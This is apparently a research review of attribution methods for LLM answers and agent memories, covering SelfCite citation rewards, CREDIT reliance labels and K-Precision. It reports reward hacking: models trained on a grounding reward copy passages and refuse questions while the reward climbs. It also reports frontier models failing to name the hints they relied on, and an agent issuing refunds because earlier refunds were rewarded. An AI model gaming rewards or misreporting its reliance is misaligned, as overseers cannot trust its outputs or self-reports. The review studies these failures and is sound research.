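Attribution gets harder when an agent works in steps, because the answer may depend on a memory that the agent read much earlier and has since summarised. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". The claim came from an earlier message where the agent worked out that the customer was eligible, based on the customer's health reason and an insurance record it had looked up using the customer's ID. Ordinary attribution gave its highest score to a message that confirmed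 the cancellation and didn't mention insurance.

Tokengeist traces the claim backwards by using an existing attribution method to find the earlier turns that matter most, up to three, and then applying the same method to each of those turns. The search follows a tool's result back to the request that produced it, and stops at messages from the user or the system, or after eight steps.

Tang and colleagues tested this on 3,592 statements from conversations in which agents used tools. The table shows results for the customer-service conversations from TauBench. "Sources found" is the share of original sources that the method reached. "Links" is an F1 score, out of 100, for identifying which turns depend on which.

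| Method | Sources found, one step | Sources found, traced back | Links, one step | Links, traced back |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average attention (Qwen2.5-7B) | 16.0% | 88.5% | 20.6 | 55.0 |
| Embedding similarity | 39.8% | 76.5% | 10.3 | 14.7 |

Tracing back helped both methods find the original sources. Text similarity was still poor at finding the links, probably because many turns in one conversation discuss the same booking. A loop that scores memories by similarity to the final answer would have the same problem and would tend to credit the latest restatement of a fact.

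These results measure agreement with a record of where information came from. AI models produced the links counted as correct, and people checked samples and resolved some disagreements. Tang and colleagues say that the links don't represent the model's internal causes. Even if each link showed that one message relied on another, the last message in a chain might not rely on the first. Suppose an agent reads a customer's address and a baggage policy, summarises both in one message, and later answers a question about baggage. The answer relies on the summary, and the summary relies on the address, but changing the address wouldn't change the answer. Tokengeist could include the address in its trace, because after the first step it explains each whole message, not just the relevant part.

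Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, instead reveal an agent's history to the model one step at a time and measure how much each step raises the log-probability of the action the agent eventually took. They then delete sentences within the most influential steps. In one of their examples, a customer asks about a delayed delivery and the agent issues a refund. The method traces the refund to a memory that earlier refunds had received high scores. A feedback loop could encourage this kind of behaviour.

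The method adds the steps in only one order. When two memories are duplicates, it therefore gives nearly all the credit to the first, and when the agent needs two memories together, it gives nearly all the credit to the second. Qian and colleagues tested nine agent histories, eight of which they designed themselves, so the results show that the method can give sensible explanations but not how often it does.

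### Scoring whole sessions

A simple extension would be to credit an entire past session according to its Jaccard overlap with the new answer. There appears to be no documented memory system that does this. Related systems use either a different unit or a different score:

- *MemSifter* (2026) ranks whole sessions, but before the model answers. It compares each session with the request by embedding similarity, then has a smaller model judge their relevance.
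- *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026) uses Jaccard overlap to describe how queries and results change within a search session.
- *Beyond Recall* (2026) uses it to compare the facts that different memory systems retrieve for the same question.

Jaccard overlap gives longer texts lower scores, which would be a particular problem for whole sessions. A session with 2,000 distinct words that includes all five content words of "Book Casa Verde for Dana on Friday" would score 0.0025. A session with 100 distinct words that mentions only Dana would score 0.0096, almost four times as much.

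Deleting the session's transcript may not reveal the agent's reliance on it either. Leto, for example, writes a short user profile from past sessions and includes it with every request. If the profile says that Dana can't eat shellfish, the agent will still avoid Ocean Grill after someone deletes the original conversation. A proper test would remove or change the fact in the transcript, the profile and every summary that repeats it, then repeat the restaurant request.

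## Attribution scores as training rewards and research labels

In a memory system, a wrong attribution score changes which notes the agent retrieves. If developers train a model on that score, the mistake becomes part of the model's weights. If researchers treat the score as the correct answer when comparing methods, they will tend to prefer methods that make the same mistake.

### Rewarding citations that the answer depends on

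Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, trained a model to cite the sentences it had used, with a reward that requires no human labels. Suppose the model writes a statement $r$ and cites the sentences $E$ from its input $C$. The reward has two parts:

$$\text{Necessity} = \log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E), \qquad \text{Sufficiency} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)$$

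Necessity is the likelihood drop when all the cited sentences are missing. Sufficiency is the change in log-probability when only the cited sentences remain. Adding the two cancels $\log p(r \mid C)$:

$$\text{Reward} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

The reward is therefore high if the cited sentences alone make the statement much more likely than the rest of the input does.

Chuang and colleagues sampled ten citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model to prefer these citations to its original ones, using 2,000 document-question pairs. The preferred and rejected responses contained the same statements, and the accuracy of the model's answers barely changed.

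Selecting citations by the ablation reward raised their quality, measured by an F1 score out of 100, from 73.8 to 77.5. Training alone raised it to 77.9, and combining the two raised it to 79.1. On HotpotQA, selecting the citation to which the model assigned the highest probability lowered F1 from 64.1 to 63.4, while selecting by the ablation reward raised it to 68.8.

However, GPT-4o graded the citations by whether they supported the statements. The gains show that using a reward based on reliance helps find supporting sentences, but nobody tested whether the new citations were more faithful. The comparison with ContextCite, which scored 68.9 with 256 ablations per response, has the same problem.

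### When the model already knows the fact

The reward works poorly for facts that the model could state without the passages. Suppose passage A says when the stadium opened and the other passages are irrelevant. If the model doesn't already know the year, removing passage A might lower the statement's probability from 0.90 to 0.05. If the model does know the year, removing the passage might lower the probability only from 0.97 to 0.93.

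| Citation | Reward if the model doesn't know the year | Reward if it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passage A | 2.89 | 0.04 |
| An irrelevant passage | −2.89 | −0.04 |
| No citation | −2.89 | −0.04 |

Passage A is still the best choice for a known fact, but its lead shrinks from 5.78 to 0.08. Small differences in wording can easily change a log-probability by more than that, so the choice between citations becomes nearly random. SelfCite only compares citations for the same statement, which limits the problem. A system that added up the rewards over whole answers would do worse, because it would give larger rewards for citing obscure facts than for citing familiar ones.

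The right citation for a fact the model already knows isn't obvious. *CiteEval* (2025) excludes statements that rest entirely on parametric knowledge from its citation tests, and points out that earlier tests implicitly penalised or promoted them. But it counts a statement as parametric only if the fact is absent from the passages, the question and the rest of the response, so a fact that is in both the passages and the model's memory still needs a citation. That is sensible for readers who want to check a claim, but it tests whether a passage supports the claim, not whether the model relied on the passage.

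The reward handles duplicates better than leave-one-out does. If passages A and B both give a year that the model hasn't memorised, citing A alone gets a reward of 0, because B still supplies the year. Citing an irrelevant passage gets −2.89, so A scores higher. But citing both A and B gets 2.89, so the reward favours citing every copy.

Adding another relevant sentence to a citation usually raises the reward and rarely lowers it much. Chuang and colleagues found that the citations with the highest rewards were slightly longer than the originals, and that a model trained on them without correcting for length learned to cite too much. Its average citation grew from 83.5 tokens to 152.9, and F1 on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5. They fixed this by adding random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training data, so that length no longer distinguished good citations from bad ones.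 F1 then rose to 71.5. Training on 8,000 examples instead of 2,000 undid most of the gain, with an F1 of 64.4 and an average length of 195.2 tokens.

Citations can also help train agents that work in many steps. *Self-Credit* (2026) uses a model's own citations to decide which steps get credit for the result. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, Qwen3-32B scored 47.0 with its own citations and 38.6 with random ones. This strongly suggests that the citations carry useful information, but they could help by marking the steps that found good evidence, whether or not the final answer relied on it.

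A citation reward also doesn't always explain a system's success. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to write research reports, switched off its citation reward halfway through training. The average score was 61.2 with the reward switched off and 60.6 with it left on.

### How a reward can teach copying

SelfCite's reward applies to citations, so a model can't increase it by changing the wording of its answer. A reward for the answer itself can change what the model writes. For example, if developers rewarded the share of an answer's words that appear in the passages, a model could get the maximum reward by copying any sentence from them.

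The closest experiment used a different reward, the share of an answer's sentences that a checking model considers supported by the passages. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, found that this reward also teaches copying, because a copied sentence is almost always supported. If $s_c$ is the share of copied sentences that the checker accepts, $s_a$ the share of the model's own sentences that it accepts, and $\rho$ the share of sentences that the model copies, then

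$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

Suppose the checker accepts 98% of copied sentences and 90% of the others. A model that goes from copying 20% of its sentences to copying 80% increases its reward from 0.916 to 0.964 without getting any better at writing supported sentences.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward by reinforcement learning, with and without two common safeguards. These are the results on ASQA:

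| Training | Reward | Words copied | Answer length | Refusals | Correct answers included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 words | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Reward only | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 words | 0% | 27.6% |
| Reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 words | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Reward, with a penalty for copying | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 words | 64.5% | 20.2% |

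The reward rose in every version while the answers got worse. A penalty for copying stopped the copying, but the model then refused most questions and filled many of its answers with sentences such as "The song was released", which the question alone supports.

A word-overlap reward would probably encourage copying even more, because the checker can give a full score to a good paraphrase, whereas an overlap score drops with every word the model changes. As the model copied more, the overlap score would also become a better measure of reliance, since a model that reproduces a long sentence from the passage has usually taken it from there. Someone who validated the score on the trained model could then conclude that it works well, even though training had made the answers worse.

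Human judges can also encourage copying. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), models trained to write summaries that people preferred copied whole sentences 71% of the time on one dataset and 98% on another. According to the paper, the models did this because copying is the easiest way to be accurate.

Pham and colleagues address this by rewarding a sentence only if the model wrote it itself, the passages support it, and the question alone does not. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, this reduced the error rate of the model's own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported ones by a median of 46%. It is a much better reward for support but still not a reward for reliance, because a sentence the model writes from memory gets full credit if the passages happen to agree with it.

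### Labels from rerunning the model

Zhou and colleagues made labels by withholding each hint and asking again four times, instead of using these proxies. They used the labels to check whether models correctly report what they rely on.

On 1,708 questions, eleven frontier models were asked to end each answer with a line naming any information the answer depended on. Balanced accuracy averages how often a model names an influential hint and how often it leaves out one that made no difference. The models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing gives 0.50. Nine of them named only 1% to 31% of the influential hints. GPT-5 mini named 71% of the influential hints, but also 65% of those that made no difference.

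Models that process images as well as text have a similar problem. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) asked such models to predict how they would answer without one of their inputs, then removed that input. In a check with several wordings of the question, the answers changed more often than the models had predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons and less often in four.

Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Their method, CREDIT, keeps the model's own reasoning and answer and replaces only the final line, which names the information if it was labeled influential and reads "none" otherwise. Training on these examples raised the four models' scores from a range of 0.49 to 0.80 to a range of 0.85 to 0.90. When the researchers shuffled the labels among the examples, Qwen3-8B scored 0.50, so the gain came from the labels rather than practice with the format.

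Accuracy also depended on the kinds of information in the training data. Training only on users' suggestions reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on search-tool results from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model learned to credit either the user or nothing.

Good labels can still make a poor training reward. In a reinforcement-learning version, the model earned a point whenever its final line matched the label. About 79% of the answers didn't depend on the hint, so a model that always wrote "none" would earn most of the points. Balanced accuracy never rose above 0.54. Zhou and colleagues note that they left out parts of the method they adapted, including balancing the answers that depended on the hint with those that didn't, so this isn't a fair test of that method.

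### How easy cases make a bad rule look good

The shortcut that Zhou and colleagues compared with CREDIT, which credits a hint whenever the answer matches it, shows how a proxy can pass a validation test. An influential hint always matches the answer by definition, so the rule never misses one. Its mistakes are all cases where the model would have given the same answer anyway. If $A$ is the number of those cases and $D$ is the number of cases where the answer doesn't match the hint, then

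$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{D}{A + D}\right)$$

The rule's score therefore depends on how many non-matching answers the test contains. Here is an invented example:

| Test set | Influential | Matches, but not influential | Doesn't match | Score of the matching rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 correct hints | 20 | 75 | 5 | 0.53 |
| 100 wrong hints | 20 | 2 | 78 | 0.99 |
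| Both sets together | 40 | 77 | 83 | 0.76 |
| 100 correct and 300 wrong hints | 80 | 81 | 239 | 0.87 |
| Only matching answers from both sets | 40 | 77 | 0 | 0.50 |

Adding 200 more wrong hints raises the score from 0.76 to 0.87, but the rule still scores 0.50 on answers that match the hint. Those are the cases people care about, because when an answer doesn't match the hint, it is already clear that the model didn't adopt it.

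The real results follow this pattern. For the two Qwen models, the rule scored 0.97 to 0.99 with wrong hints. With correct hints, it scored 0.53 to 0.58, while CREDIT scored 0.72 to 0.83. Among matching answers, the three main CREDIT models scored 0.69 to 0.82.

The rule works better when the model can answer few of the questions without a hint. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B could answer only about a fifth of one set of questions on its own, so when its answer matched a correct hint, it usually needed the hint. On that model, the rule scored 0.77 to 0.81 with correct hints. It also matched or beat CREDIT when the input contained two hints with different answers (0.82 to 0.96, against 0.75 to 0.79, on the larger set of questions). Agreement is decent evidence of reliance when the model is unlikely to produce the answer by itself, just as word overlap works well for a random confirmation code.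 Validating a rule in those conditions does not justify using it on familiar facts.

Training on good labels doesn't fully remove the confusion between agreement and reliance. Of the 142 times that the trained Qwen3-8B wrongly credited a piece of information, 139 were in answers that agreed with it. Asking the untrained models whether they knew the answer was less accurate still. Among answers that agreed with the information, this method scored 0.56 to 0.66 on the two larger question sets, even with the best possible threshold.

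### Yardsticks validated for support

Papers use the term "context attribution" for both reliance and support. In ContextCite, it means the effect of removing a source. In *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering*, Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues (2025) use it for finding the sentences that support an answer. They choose sentences from Wikipedia, have a language model write a question and answer based on them, and use the chosen sentences as labels. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on about a million of these examples reached an F1 of 78.2 on HotpotQA, compared with 52.5 for a model 70 times its size without this training.

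In a study with 12 people, highlighting the sentences that the small model chose reduced the average time to check an answer from 172 to 149 seconds, with slightly higher accuracy (86.4% against 84.1%). But the labels can't show what a model relied on, because the sentences were chosen before any model had answered the question from the full set of articles. A researcher who graded an ablation method against these labels would penalise it for correctly showing that a model had answered from memory.

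Word-overlap measures have a similar limitation. Adlakha and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, proposed K-Precision, the share of the words in a response that also appear in the passage:

$$\text{K-Precision} = \frac{\text{number of response words found in the passage}}{\text{number of words in the response}}$$

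Four models answered questions using passages that contained the answers, and annotators judged whether the passages fully, partially or not at all supported each response. On 544 responses, K-Precision's rank correlation with these judgements was 0.50. As evaluators, GPT-4 did slightly better at 0.55 and GPT-3.5 did much worse at 0.24. K-Precision's result is good for a measure that takes almost no compute.

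Changing the denominator to the number of words in the passage gives K-Recall, which is close to the unigram recall that MEMOIR uses to credit memories. K-Recall's correlation with the annotators' judgements was −0.14. One likely reason is that a long response repeats more of the passage but also has more room for unsupported additions. K-Precision's agreement with the annotators is therefore not evidence for unigram recall. The K-Recall result doesn't prove that unigram recall ranks the memories behind a single answer badly, though, because the correlation compares different responses to different passages.

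K-Precision can be high even when the passage doesn't fully support the response. Adlakha and colleagues found that partially supported responses tended to follow the passage's wording and change a few details. A response that changes only the year in "The stadium opened in 1951" still has a K-Precision of 0.80.

The larger problem for measuring reliance is that the annotators saw only the question, the passage and the response. These are enough to judge whether the passage supports the response, but they don't show what the model would have written without the passage. If a model would name Ottawa as the capital of Canada whatever the passage contained, its answer still gets a K-Precision of 1 and the annotators' approval when the passage names Ottawa. Replacing the word count with a better judge of support wouldn't help, since entailment checkers were close to chance at identifying which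 claims came from the model's memory.

In the same study, Alpaca and Llama-2 had the same K-Precision on Natural Questions, 69.4%. Adlakha and colleagues also told the models to say "I don't know" if the passage didn't contain the answer. Given an irrelevant passage, Llama-2 declined to answer 97.8% of the time and Alpaca never did. Given the right passage, Llama-2 still declined 57.8% of the time. These figures partly measure how well each model follows instructions, so they aren't a clean test of reliance. But the two models responded very differently to a change of passage, and their K-Precision scores didn't reflect that difference.

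### Testing a cheap score on a sample of interventions

Developers can't rerun a model for every answer, but they can rerun it for a few hundred and check whether a score that takes less compute predicts the results. They first need to decide which change to the input they want to test. SelfCite's reward and CREDIT's labels both concern what happens when information is missing. To learn whether an answer would follow a corrected document, developers need to edit the document, because deleting text can give a different result.

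The sample should consist mostly of answers that agree with the source, since agreement alone can't show whether the source influenced them. In the invented table, 40 of the 117 matching answers were influential. At that rate, about 290 matching answers would include 100 influential ones, enough to measure a balanced accuracy near 0.8 to within about 0.05. Rerunning each answer four times would take about 1,200 reruns. One rerun per answer may be nearly as good. In Zhou and colleagues' data, a single extra answer reproduced the four-answer labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, though that figure is somewhat optimistic because the single answer was one of the four.

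Reading some of the labels can also reveal questionable ones. Annotators who examined 100 of the trained Qwen3-8B's errors questioned 8 of the labels. In one case, the model answered "raindrops" with the hint and mostly "rain" without it. The automatic judge treated these as different answers and labelled the hint influential.

For a memory system, the test should compare memories retrieved for the same request. A developer could delete each of the five memories in turn, or edit the fact in each, and check whether the memory with the highest overlap score is the one whose deletion or edit changes the answer. Shuffling the scores among the memories gives a baseline. Unlike the correlation that Anand and colleagues reported, this test would give a different result if the credit went to the wrong memories.

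If the score becomes a reward, the developer has to repeat the test during training, because the model's reliance can change. A wrong hint turned 51% of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's correct answers into wrong ones before CREDIT training and 40% afterwards. Some of the original labels no longer described the model, so Zhou and colleagues reran each trained model to make new labels for their evaluation. The test should also change the input in a way that the reward doesn't, since Hsia and colleagues showed that a model can get excellent deletion scores without behaving any differently on normal inputs. For example, after training on a deletion reward like SelfCite's, a developer could put a different year in each of two passages, ask when the stadium opened, and check whether the model cites the passage containing the year it gives.
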